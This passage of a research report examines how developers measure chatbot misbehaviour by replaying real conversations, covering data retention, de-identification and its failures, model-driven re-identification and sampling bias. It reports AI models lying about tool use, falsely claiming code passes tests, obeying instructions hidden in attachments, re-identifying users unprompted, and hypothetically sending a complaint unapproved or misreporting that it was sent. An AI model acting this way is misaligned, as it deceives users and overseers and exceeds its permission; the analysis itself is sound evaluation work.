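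Sometimes the employer has little choice either. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required even customers with zero-retention agreements to accept 30 days' storage from June 9, 2026 to use its most capable models. The storage was meant to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, and Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if it was flagged for serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A large customer can press for a concession like this far more effectively than the employee who typed the prompt.

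### Withdrawing after a conversation has entered a test

Opting out and deleting a conversation may not remove it from a test set that already includes part of it. At OpenAI, opting out applies only to new conversations. Deleting a chat removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. Once Google's reviewers have seen a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

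If a user turns the setting off, Anthropic goes further and stops using earlier chats as well as new ones for future training, though it doesn't remove them from training runs already in progress or from finished models. In its help pages, Anthropic doesn't extend this promise to tests.

Companies can protect users by cutting the link between a transcript and an account, but this makes late withdrawal harder because they can't easily find the copy that a person wants removed. A company that keeps the link can honour the request, but it can also identify the user. One compromise is to store the link separately, with strict limits on access, and destroy it when the test set is retired. Before each new run, software could then drop every prefix whose author has since opted out or deleted the original.

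Removing text from a test is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Removing the pharmacist's prefix from a large random sample would barely change a misbehaviour rate, and the company wouldn't need to correct published figures. One conversation matters more in a small regression set, but evaluators could keep the comparison fair by recalculating the older models' scores without it.

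## De-identification and how it fails

The first step in de-identification is to remove the link between a transcript and the user's account, which Williams and colleagues did for all 1.3 million of their conversations. Methods range from stopping there and leaving the text unchanged to replacing names and places with realistic false ones. Even the most thorough method would leave enough detail in the pharmacist's conversation for people in Ostley to recognise her.

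### Methods of removing identifying details

A company cuts the account link by deleting the user's name, email address, payment details and IP address from the record. If it also discards any code that ties her conversations together, nobody can easily combine this conversation with the others. The text stays exactly as she typed it, including Marrick's name.

Pattern-matching software searches the text itself for strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. It would change nothing in the pharmacist's conversation, which contains no such string. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports phone numbers in only 0.41% of the conversations in WildChat, the public collection, but at that rate, 1.3 million conversations would still include about 5,300 with a phone number.

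Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a trained detector, a model that uses the surrounding words to determine whether "Rose" is a colleague or a flower. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter for public download in April 2026 and uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and labels them all in a single pass. It has eight labels, for private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, so that "Daniel Marrick" is labeled as one name rather than two fragments.

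Recall is the share of identifiers that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the items it flags that are identifiers. In the filter's model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large benchmark of artificial text in six languages.

In the pharmacist's conversation, the filter should find "Daniel Marrick" and probably "Ostley". The chatbot's letter may also call him "Mr Marrick" or "D.M.", and OpenAI lists initials and heavy use of titles among the things the filter can miss. More seriously, even with 100% recall, the filter would leave the pregnancy, drug problem, job and employer in the text, because no label covers them. OpenAI chose to preserve context that isn't strongly linked to a person, and it states that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

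Once software has found a personal detail, it can replace it with a label or an invented substitute. Labels are simple, but everyone gets the same one. In OpenAI's own example email, the filter labels both the sender and the recipient PRIVATE_PERSON. It also masks a product launch date, which isn't personal. Realistic substitutes would turn Daniel Marrick of Ostley into someone like Peter Hollin of Farnbrook. They keep people distinct and help hide any names the software missed, because a reader can't tell which names are real. But a real Peter Hollin may exist, and his name would appear next to an allegation of drug use.

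| Method | What it takes out of the pharmacist's conversation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the account link | Her name, contact details and IP address | Every word of the conversation |
| Pattern matching | Nothing more | Every word of the conversation |
| Trained detector with labels | Marrick's name and probably the town's | Her job, the pregnancy, the opioids, the missing stock, the night shifts |
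| Trained detector with substitutes | The same names, with false ones in their place | The same facts |

### Identifiers that the software misses

Software with 98% recall can still leave identifiers in many conversations, because a conversation can contain several and the software has to find all of them. If it finds each one with probability *R*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of *n* identifiers is 1 − *R*^*n*. With 98% recall and five identifiers, that is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If a tenth of 1.3 million conversations contain five identifiers each, about 12,500 of those 130,000 keep at least one.

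These inputs are illustrative. The 1.3 million is the size of OpenAI's study, but it is an assumption that a tenth of the conversations contain identifiers and that each of those contains five, and the 98% is a benchmark score for the public version of the filter. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, since software that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it every time. In the extreme case, where the software finds either all five identifiers in a conversation or none, only 2,600 conversations would leak, but each would leak all five identifiers.

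The assumed tenth may be too high. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in four countries had donated. The model found personal information, broadly defined to include a person's job, habits or mood, in 34.5% of them. It put only 2% of those messages, or about 0.7% of the total, in the personal identifiers category.

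The assumed recall, on the other hand, is probably too high for conversations like the pharmacist's. OpenAI reports that the filter's recall fell to 79.5% on an artificial set of medical and legal questions. At that rate, 68% of conversations with five identifiers would keep at least one, or about 89,000 conversations instead of 12,500. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the set's training examples raised recall to 96%. But the set counts only details about the person asking the question as identifiers, so fine-tuning on it would presumably train the filter to leave Marrick's name in.

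Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, got similar results in an outside test of the public version on 32 benchmarks. On English sets of personal data, recall ranged from 49% to 85%. It was lowest for financial documents, where the filter often missed details such as employers' names. The filter did much better with email addresses and phone numbers than with names and postal addresses. Uppala counted a find only if it matched the identifier character for character, which is stricter than OpenAI's headline measure and explains some of the difference from OpenAI's results.

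The filter also depends on nearby clues. In OpenAI's tests, recall was 86.3% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the identifier, but 58.4% when there was no clue, and only 21.4% for addresses without one. OpenAI also found that recall dropped as the clue moved further from the identifier, and in a conversation the clue may be several messages back.

Results for other scripts conflict. Uppala found that the filter missed almost all names in Persian and Ukrainian text, while OpenAI reports recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian. OpenAI tested the filter on artificial examples of personal data that it had generated, whereas Uppala used encyclopaedic and news text, in which many of the names probably belong to public figures whom the filter is meant to ignore. The filter did poorly on that text even in English. Neither test used real conversations in these languages,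 so it is unclear how well the filter protects users who write in them.

### Traits that a model can infer

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that nobody can write a complete rule for finding private information in free text, because whether a detail is private depends on its context. Software that follows a list of identifiers will therefore leave some private information in or remove so much that the text becomes useless. According to the paper, removal reduces the risk, but by an unknown amount.

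Researchers have since tried to measure what identifying information remains after de-identification. Staab and colleagues showed early on that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from people's writing on Reddit. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, but that a model makes the work much cheaper.

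Zaman and Garimella tested this on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated them and answered a short survey. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to infer three traits from the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column shows the score for always guessing the most common answer.

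| Trait | Most common answer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The model typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages to guess their country and gender. Some of these guesses are easy, since a person writing in Portuguese is probably Brazilian if Brazil is the only Portuguese-speaking country in the study. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether software removed place names before the test, so mentions of cities may also have helped.

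The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model mistook nearly half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and mistook many Nigerians and Pakistanis with good English for Americans or Britons. It didn't correctly place anyone aged 45 or over. De-identification therefore protects people unevenly. It does least for those who fit the model's assumptions, while the model may attribute false traits to others.

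A test set with one conversation per person gives an attacker less information than complete histories would, but one conversation can still reveal a lot about someone. In the worst case reported in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes, including clinical ones, from a single conversation.

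### Finding a person's record in masked data

Country, gender and age don't identify anyone by themselves. The risk is greater if an attacker already knows something about a person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) split records into single statements and gave a simulated attacker three reworded statements from each record. Search software then chose the masked record that best matched them, and a language model estimated how much of the original record's information that match still contained.

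After Microsoft's commercial masking tool processed a set of patient descriptions, the attacker could still get 74% of the information. For unmasked records, the figure was 85% rather than 100%, partly because the search sometimes picked the wrong record. The tool removed names and dates as intended but left patients' medical histories, test results and social circumstances.

The team repeated the test on its own summaries of WildChat conversations. The search found the right conversation 97% of the time without masking and 82% of the time with Microsoft's tool. In the most protective removal method, a model guesses a person's traits from the text, rewrites the text to defeat those guesses, and repeats this twice. This lowered the figure to 65%, but about 54% of the information still leaked. A company that checked its masking by counting words shared with the original would overestimate the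 protection, because rewriting changes the words more than the facts.

The patient descriptions in these tests come from medical exam questions, so no real patient was at risk. The tests favour the attacker, who has three correct facts and knows that the person is in the data, but some people do start with that much knowledge. Marrick knows when he worked nights, that the stock came up short afterwards and which of his colleagues is pregnant. If he got hold of the masked transcript, he could work out who had reported him, and he would learn that she was afraid of losing shifts.

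### Naming strangers with language models

An attacker who starts with no particular person in mind has a harder task. In 2006, AOL released users' search histories without their names, and the release became a standard example of how such data can still identify people, though identifying them took patience and skill. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that could search the web on 40 of those histories. They discarded histories in which users had searched for their own names, then chose ones that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 cases, the model proposed an identity that the team could confirm from public evidence. The team had picked promising histories, so this isn't the rate for ordinary users.

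Lermen and colleagues studied a larger group of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of what the users had written. A model with web search correctly named 226 of the users, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

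The closest public parallel to a set of chatbot transcripts is a collection that Anthropic released in December 2025. It contains 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Three teams have tried to identify the participants:

- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and matched six to specific publications, for less than $0.50 each.
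- Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists and rejected two other matches that the model had proposed.
- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that survived several rounds of checking, or 3.4%.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches. The large gap between 3.4% and the rates for scientists suggests that the risk depends mostly on how much public information exists about a person. The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project, and that description can be enough to identify a paper. The pharmacist has no such paper, so a stranger searching online would probably have more trouble identifying her than her colleagues would.

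When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

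Wen and Li could not check guesses about who gave real interviews, so they wrote 822 artificial ones based on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities. The best models named the right person in about 48% of them. Six models were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could discard their less confident guesses. Three open-weight models also named 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

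Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The table shows the average share of these interviews that twelve model set-ups identified.

| Treatment of the interview | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Identifying facts replaced by plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
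| Passages deleted that a specially trained model had marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |

After masking with Presidio, a widely used open-source program from Microsoft, at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Masking did little because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about a role, a project and a period of time. False facts worked better, but some models detected that they contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors. This defence would also be hard for a company to copy, because the software worked from a list of true facts about each person. Deletion doesn't need such a list once the marking model has been trained, so it is probably more practical.

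These people had all described themselves in public, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. The ranking of the defences is more likely to apply. It suggests that a developer should look for combinations of facts that single someone out, such as being pregnant, a pharmacist and employed at a small-town hospital, and remove at least one fact from each, even if none would count as an identifier on its own.

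### Attackers inside and outside the company

In all of these studies, the attacker has the text. A developer can keep its test transcripts on its own servers and publish only totals, as Williams and colleagues did. This is a good defence against strangers, who can't search a file they don't have. The company can also restrict access to the file and delete it, whereas nobody can recall a published dataset. Li notes that the risk to people in a published dataset may grow as models improve and more information about them appears online.

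De-identification protects users from people who can see only the test set, such as evaluators and outside contractors like those in Project Lily, but not from employees who can open the original chats. Most of these evaluators and contractors have no reason to try to identify anyone. It is more likely that one of them knows Ostley and recognises the pharmacist without trying.

Conversations also leave companies. Zaman and Garimella point out that chat logs reach researchers, public datasets and advertising systems, and that courts order companies to keep them. The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to hand over in the *New York Times* case had been internal until then. Someone who broke into a company's systems could also steal a test set. Once conversations have left a company, the studies of published data become relevant, and the quality of the masking matters a great deal.

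The models that read transcripts for the developer may also re-identify users. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although its instructions asked only for ordinary analysis. Telling a model not to identify people helps less than it appears to. In Wen and Li's test, such an instruction reduced the average share of people named from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it. A developer can avoid most of this risk by giving its judge and audit models no access to the web or to account records.

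The internal defence therefore depends mainly on restricting access to the data and deleting it promptly, while de-identification limits the damage if those measures fail. This defence is much more convincing for a short-lived random sample than for a regression set, which needs more careful masking.

### Secrets, file paths and code

Logs from coding agents contain details that can do harm even if nobody identifies the user. Anyone who finds a working password or API key (a code that gives a program access to a service) may be able to use it without knowing whose it is. Such details also turn up in ordinary chats. Zaman and Garimella used a model that classified about 8,000 of the 1.24 million donated messages as account credentials.

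OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the secrets in a benchmark of program code, with a precision of 75%. It can miss keys in new formats and keys split across several pieces of code. About a quarter of what it flags is harmless, such as sample keys and long random-looking strings, and these false positives can also distort a test. If the filter masks a string that a program needs to run, the replayed session may fail where the original succeeded, and the test then measures how the model responds to a fault the developer introduced.

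One key can appear many times in a log, for example in a settings file, a command and an error message. If it appeared 20 times and the filter caught each copy independently with 96.5% probability, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.965^20, or 51%. OpenAI's simulator searches a shared database of tool results, so a missed copy could also turn up in the replay of someone else's session. A simple remedy is to search the whole log for exact copies of anything the filter has found once, which would also work for Marrick's full name. If a company discovers a leaked key, it can also have the owner cancel it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked personal fact like the pharmacist's pregnancy.

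Identifying details in file paths are easy to overlook. The path to a user's home folder usually contains a login name, which is often the person's real name, and the folders below it may be named after a client or an unreleased product. Privacy Filter has a label for usernames that identify someone, but none for companies or projects. Each replacement name has to be the same in every command, file and output, or the agent will look for a folder that no longer exists.

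Code may be the hardest part to de-identify. Software can mask the names of contributors in its comments and change history, but if the same code is in a public repository, it can still be traced to the people who wrote it. This could affect many of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, which came from open-source developers. According to Wen and Li, that collection relied on the standard approach of masking named details.

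## Whose conversations are missing from the sample

Better masking would protect the people in a test set but would not make it more complete. In OpenAI's study, some kinds of conversation never reached the masking software.

A sample is representative only of a particular population. It represents that population if every kind of conversation that affects the result appears in roughly the right proportion. OpenAI describes its test prompts as representative of recent usage. In the paper itself, Williams and colleagues are more careful and say their rates best represent a "filtered slice" of traffic. That slice is the eligible traffic, meaning the conversations that consent, contracts and software allowed the team to sample. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know the rates for everyone who will use it.

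### What OpenAI left out

The main study covered ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. The table below lists groups it left out. The right-hand column is inferred from how people tend to use each service, because Williams and colleagues publish no comparable rates for these groups.

| Excluded traffic | Misbehaviour the omission could hide |
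|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model improvement | False claims in conversations that people consider private, such as those about health, law or work |
| Temporary chats | Sexual content, or bad advice about self-harm, if people use these chats for things they don't want in their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Misreported work on long business tasks, or invented results from a company's own tools |
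| API | Emotional dependence encouraged by companion apps, or faults triggered by a customer's system prompt |
| Codex | Deleted files, misused passwords, or false reports that code passes its tests |
| OpenAI employees | Faults that appear when expert users push a model hard |
| Conversations with attachments | Claims to have read a file that the model never opened, or obedience to instructions hidden in a document |

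Leaving out employees probably makes the sample more like the public. The separate replay of Codex sessions doesn't fill that gap, because it covered only OpenAI's own staff. Leaving out conversations with attachments is more serious, because people routinely ask chatbots about contracts, essays and test results. The team's software could not yet process attachments, so these conversations were missing even when the user had consented.

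Temporary chats are a special case because people choose them one conversation at a time. The pharmacist might let ChatGPT keep her chats about recipes and holiday plans but open a temporary chat to write about Marrick. The sample would then include her but leave out the one conversation in which the model lied to her about checking the regulation.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose a share *q* of all traffic is eligible. Let *r_in* be the misbehaviour rate in eligible traffic and *r_out* the rate in the rest. The true rate across all traffic is:

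*r* = *q* · *r_in* + (1 − *q*) · *r_out*

Even a perfect replay of eligible conversations estimates only *r_in*, so its error is:

*r_in* − *r* = (1 − *q*) · (*r_in* − *r_out*)

The error does not depend on the sample size. It is zero only if all traffic is eligible or the two rates are equal.

For example, suppose 60% of traffic is eligible, and a model lies about its tools 30 times per 100,000 replies in eligible traffic and 90 times per 100,000 in the rest. The true rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 per 100,000, which is 1.8 times the forecast of 30 from eligible traffic alone. With 200,000 replayed conversations, the 95% confidence interval around that forecast runs from about 22 to 38. With 20 million, it narrows to between 29 and 31. Neither interval contains the true rate, so the larger sample only makes the developer more confident in an incorrect forecast.

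Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues measured outcomes in the same kind of traffic they drew their prefixes from, as the method requires. In the example, the developer would forecast 30, observe 30 and conclude that the simulation was perfect. The accuracy figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts, including the median error of 1.5, therefore show how well the method predicts behaviour within the filtered traffic.

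Comparing two models on the same traffic, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, helps only if rates in the excluded conversations change in the same way as rates in the others. Suppose a new model still lies 30 times per 100,000 in eligible traffic but now lies 180 times per 100,000 elsewhere, because it handles companies' internal tools badly. The true rate across all traffic rises from 54 to 90, but the comparison shows no change.

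Developers can at least calculate how different the missing conversations would have to be to make a forecast wrong by a given factor. For the true rate to be twice the forecast, the rate in the missing conversations (*r_out*) must be (2 − *q*)/(1 − *q*) times the rate in the eligible ones (*r_in*), where *q* is the share of traffic that is eligible. This is 3.5 times if *q* is 60%, 11 times if it is 90%, and 26 times if it is 96%. Readers of a published forecast could do this calculation if the developer disclosed *q*, but Williams and colleagues don't report it.

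### Who withholds their data

Medical research offers the best evidence on whether people who withhold data differ from people who share it, since investigators there can sometimes compare the two groups. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that reused patients' records. When researchers asked people to opt in, an average of 84% agreed. In the only study that relied purely on opting out, 96.8% stayed in. One study of Australian parents tried both procedures and got consent from 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. People who opted in were more likely to be male, well educated and well off. The studies varied so much that the reviewers drew few general conclusions.

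It is hard to predict which way health will bias a sample. In *REPRESENT*, a study of a large Swiss hospital, 23% of 44,819 former patients signed a general consent form. Those who signed were older than those who didn't respond, more often Swiss, and more likely to have several illnesses. By contrast, *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial with angina patients in which the opt-in group was in better health than the opt-out group. Only 38% of patients came to the clinic under opt-in, compared with 50% under opt-out. *Consenting to health record linkage* reports that in a British household survey, people's willingness to link their health records varied with their social and demographic characteristics but not with their health.

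Losing part of a sample can also create false findings. Macleod and Watt had reviewed the hospital records of women with breast cancer in Glasgow without needing consent. In *The impact of consent on observational research* (2008), they repeated the analysis using only the 177 women who had later answered a questionnaire. In the full records, 15.4% of women from deprived areas had advanced cancer when they first came for treatment, compared with 6.4% from affluent areas. The smaller sample contained no advanced cases, so it could not show this difference. In that sample, 51% of women from deprived areas had received radiotherapy, compared with 31% from affluent areas, but the full records showed no significant difference.

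Macleod and Watt call this a hypothetical worst case. Few of the missing women had refused to take part. The researchers had sent questionnaires only to women with operable cancer, some women had died, and many doctors' practices had not cooperated. The study is therefore closer to OpenAI's exclusion of attachments than to a user's decision to opt out. In both cases, a practical rule removed a whole group that probably differed from the rest in what the researchers wanted to measure.

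Consent rules have changed commercial data in a similar way. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied visitors to online travel sites before and after the GDPR took effect, using data from an intermediary that works with many travel agencies. Afterwards, the intermediary could observe 12.5% fewer visitors but could track the remaining ones for longer. The economists attribute this to privacy-conscious people who had previously deleted their cookies, so each had looked like a series of brief new visitors. Once these people could opt out, they disappeared from the data, and the remaining visitors looked more loyal than the public as a whole.

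ChatGPT's setting is also opt-out, which should keep far more people in the sample than an opt-in would. There is little evidence on who opts out. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants who were shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations, and the most common concern was confusion about how training works. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) analysed users' posts, including complaints that the setting was hard to find. One person pointed out that OpenAI had renamed it while the guides still used the old name.

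If people need some knowledge to find the opt-out setting, those who use it are probably more technical and more worried about privacy than average. Some will have opted out because they discuss sensitive matters. No published study seems to compare their conversations with everyone else's. OpenAI has the data to do this, but it would have to analyse conversations that people had asked it not to use for improving its models.

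### Language, age and heavy use

A group can be in the sample and still have almost no effect on the forecast. Suppose 1% of conversations are in Ukrainian and a model misbehaves ten times as often in them, at 300 per 100,000 instead of 30. The overall rate rises only from 30 to 32.7. A simulation with 200,000 prefixes would include about 2,000 in Ukrainian and produce about six flags, too few to measure the Ukrainian rate precisely. Williams and colleagues report one rate per category for all users, with no breakdown by language, country or age.

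Chatbot use is uneven between countries. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that Israel used Claude seven times as much as its working-age population would predict. A random sample of messages therefore overrepresents countries that already use a service heavily. The mix of countries is also changing. OpenAI reported that by May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

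The sample also skews young. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) reports that, among ChatGPT users who gave an age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages. A forecast based on these conversations is therefore weighted towards how a model treats young adults. Older people asking about a pension or a dementia diagnosis might get worse answers without changing the overall forecast much.

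The companies' own usage studies could show how the sample differs from the population, but they have many of the same gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers personal accounts and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says the underlying sample also leaves out people who opted out of training, people who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Leaving out banned accounts excludes, for example, the conversations of people banned for seeking help with violence, which would show how a model handles such requests.

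Williams and colleagues sampled messages uniformly, so a person who sends 100 messages a week is 100 times as likely to appear as a person who sends one. This is correct for estimating a rate per 100,000 replies, but that rate is a poor guide to how many people will encounter a fault. If lies occur independently, then at GPT-5.4's measured rate of lying about tools, someone who receives ten replies has about a 2% chance of being lied to in this way, while someone who receives 1,000 has about an 87% chance.

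Results depend partly on whether researchers sample conversations or messages. OpenAI used to build its usage statistics by sampling conversations and taking one message from each. It now samples messages directly, and says this changed some of the reported shares. Researchers can also limit the influence of heavy users. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, included at most 250 users per country and 20 conversations per user. But it also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, and beginners may run into different problems. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model and the country.

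Automated use can distort a sample even more than a heavy user can. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use develops, discarded part of the public WildChat collection because spikes in conversations looked like repeated requests from a program.

### Changes between sampling and release

Developers have to forecast next month's conversations from last month's. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied from week to week under one model with how much they changed when a new model replaced it. The weekly variation was larger for the typical category, and the switch to a new model mattered more only for the categories with the biggest changes. OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts during these weeks, so changes in what people asked don't account for all of the variation.

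Timing may have affected the GPT-5.4 forecast. Its prefixes came from conversations between December 11 and January 31, which includes the Christmas holidays, when fewer people write essays or office reports. The team measured the outcome between March 12 and 26. It had chosen a long window to smooth out seasonal effects, but later concluded that using the most recent conversations might have produced a better forecast.

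Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's own changed the simulated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is fairly reassuring, but it comes from one pair of similar models. The result also covers only the second and third weeks after release, so it leaves out users' initial experiments with the model and any habits they developed later.

Usage has changed considerably over longer periods. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% over the period studied, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT*. In August 2025, Claude's users handed tasks over to the model slightly more often than they worked through them with it (49% against 47%), but by November they worked with it more often (52% against 45%), according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). People who hand over a whole task are less likely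 to notice a false report that it is finished, so such a shift could change how much harm a fault does even if the fault occurs just as often.

The eligible group can change too. If news about human reviewers leads many people to opt out, the next sample will come from a different set of users, and a developer could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

New abilities are harder to test, because people don't ask for things they know a model can't do. If the next version of the chatbot could submit a complaint to the regulator by itself, the pharmacist might ask it to. It might then send the complaint before she had approved the wording, or tell her it had sent the complaint when it hadn't. Conversations with the old model contain no such requests, so replaying more of them wouldn't show how often the new model does either of these things. Williams and colleagues say their results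 are not evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in a model's abilities.

### How many conversations a rare event needs

If an event occurs in a small fraction *p* of conversations, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of missing it in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

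To reliably catch a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, testers need a sample of about 30 million. The 700,000 conversations that OpenAI collected for GPT-5.4 would have had a 7% chance of including such a failure.

An audit may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour from a single example. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, and wanted no more than a 5% chance that any of them would appear too rarely to be caught. Split evenly, that allows each kind at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000, a kind of misbehaviour meets that limit if it occurs at a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

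By the same ten-sightings rule, an audit would need about 157 million conversations to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in ten million. A service with hundreds of millions of users could produce that fault many times a day, yet a simulation of ordinary size might never include it.

### Correcting for the missing conversations

Of the missing conversations, those with attachments are the easiest to add. A developer would need to build tools to mask and replay uploaded files, but could then include conversations from people who have already agreed to this use. Files contain a lot of personal information, so the masking would have to be good.

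For other gaps, the usual statistical remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to kinds of conversation that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose that in the earlier example, the whole difference between the eligible rate of 30 and the true rate of 54 comes from health questions. The model lies in 210 of every 100,000 replies to them and in 10 of every 100,000 other replies, whether or not the conversation is eligible. Health questions make up 10% of eligible traffic and 40% of the rest, or 22% of all traffic. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all traffic gives 0.22 × 210 + 0.78 × 10 = 54, the true rate.

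Reweighting works here only because the model treats eligible and excluded health questions alike. If people save their most complicated health questions for temporary chats, and the model lies in 300 of every 100,000 replies there, the true rate is about 68 per 100,000, but reweighting still gives 54. The developer also has to know that health makes up 22% of all traffic, which it can't learn from eligible traffic alone. Reweighting also can't produce an estimate for a group that is entirely missing from the sample, such as conversations with attachments.

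Stratified sampling is more useful for rare events. Suppose a classifier could pick out 1% of conversations that contained 90% of the failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would then occur about once in 110,000 of the selected ones. The developer could replay about 330,000 conversations instead of 30 million, then correct the estimated rate for the oversampling. It would still have to run the classifier over some 33 million conversations to collect them, but that takes much less compute than generating and judging a reply to each. The classifier is hard to build because someone has to know roughly where a failure will occur before anyone has seen it. The method also can't include conversations that the developer has no permission to use.

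The most direct remedy is to measure the excluded traffic without letting anyone read it. After a release, software could run the judge model over the excluded conversations and report only the number of flags. If the flag rate were three times the rate in eligible conversations, as in the example, the developer could multiply its next forecast by 1.8. This assumes that the ratio stays the same from one model to the next, which the developer could check after each release.

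Companies already produce totals of this kind for other purposes. For its report *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer fixed questions about anonymised transcripts from both its chat service and its API. Counting misbehaviour the same way would be technically simple, but the developer would need a justification for doing so in each group. Business customers could agree to it by contract. OpenAI keeps copies of temporary chats for safety purposes, which would more easily justify counting dangerous replies than counting false claims about tools.

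Users who opted out are the hardest case. OpenAI excludes them even from its aggregate usage statistics. An automated count of flags would expose them much less than human review does, but many of them would still think they had refused it. The company could ask them to agree to the count separately from training. Those who agreed would again be a selected group, and if the response was close to the Swiss hospital's 23%, the count would still leave out most of the people it was meant to include.

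## Public and donated conversations as a substitute

Only a company that holds the user conversations can correct for what its sample leaves out. Government safety institutes, academics and independent auditors generally can't see private chats, and one developer can't replay another's. But they can all replay conversations that people have agreed to publish.

### Where the public conversations come from

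Researchers built WildChat by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a site on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between April 2023 and May 2024. In return, users explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their chats and publish them in de-identified form. The first release has a million conversations. A later one, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. It also gives each user's country and state and a scrambled form of the IP address, which lets researchers link chats that probably came from the same person.

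*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains another million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 IP addresses. The researchers' free site needed no registration and let people chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Vicuna-13B was the site's default, so almost half the conversations are with this open model, which few people use today.

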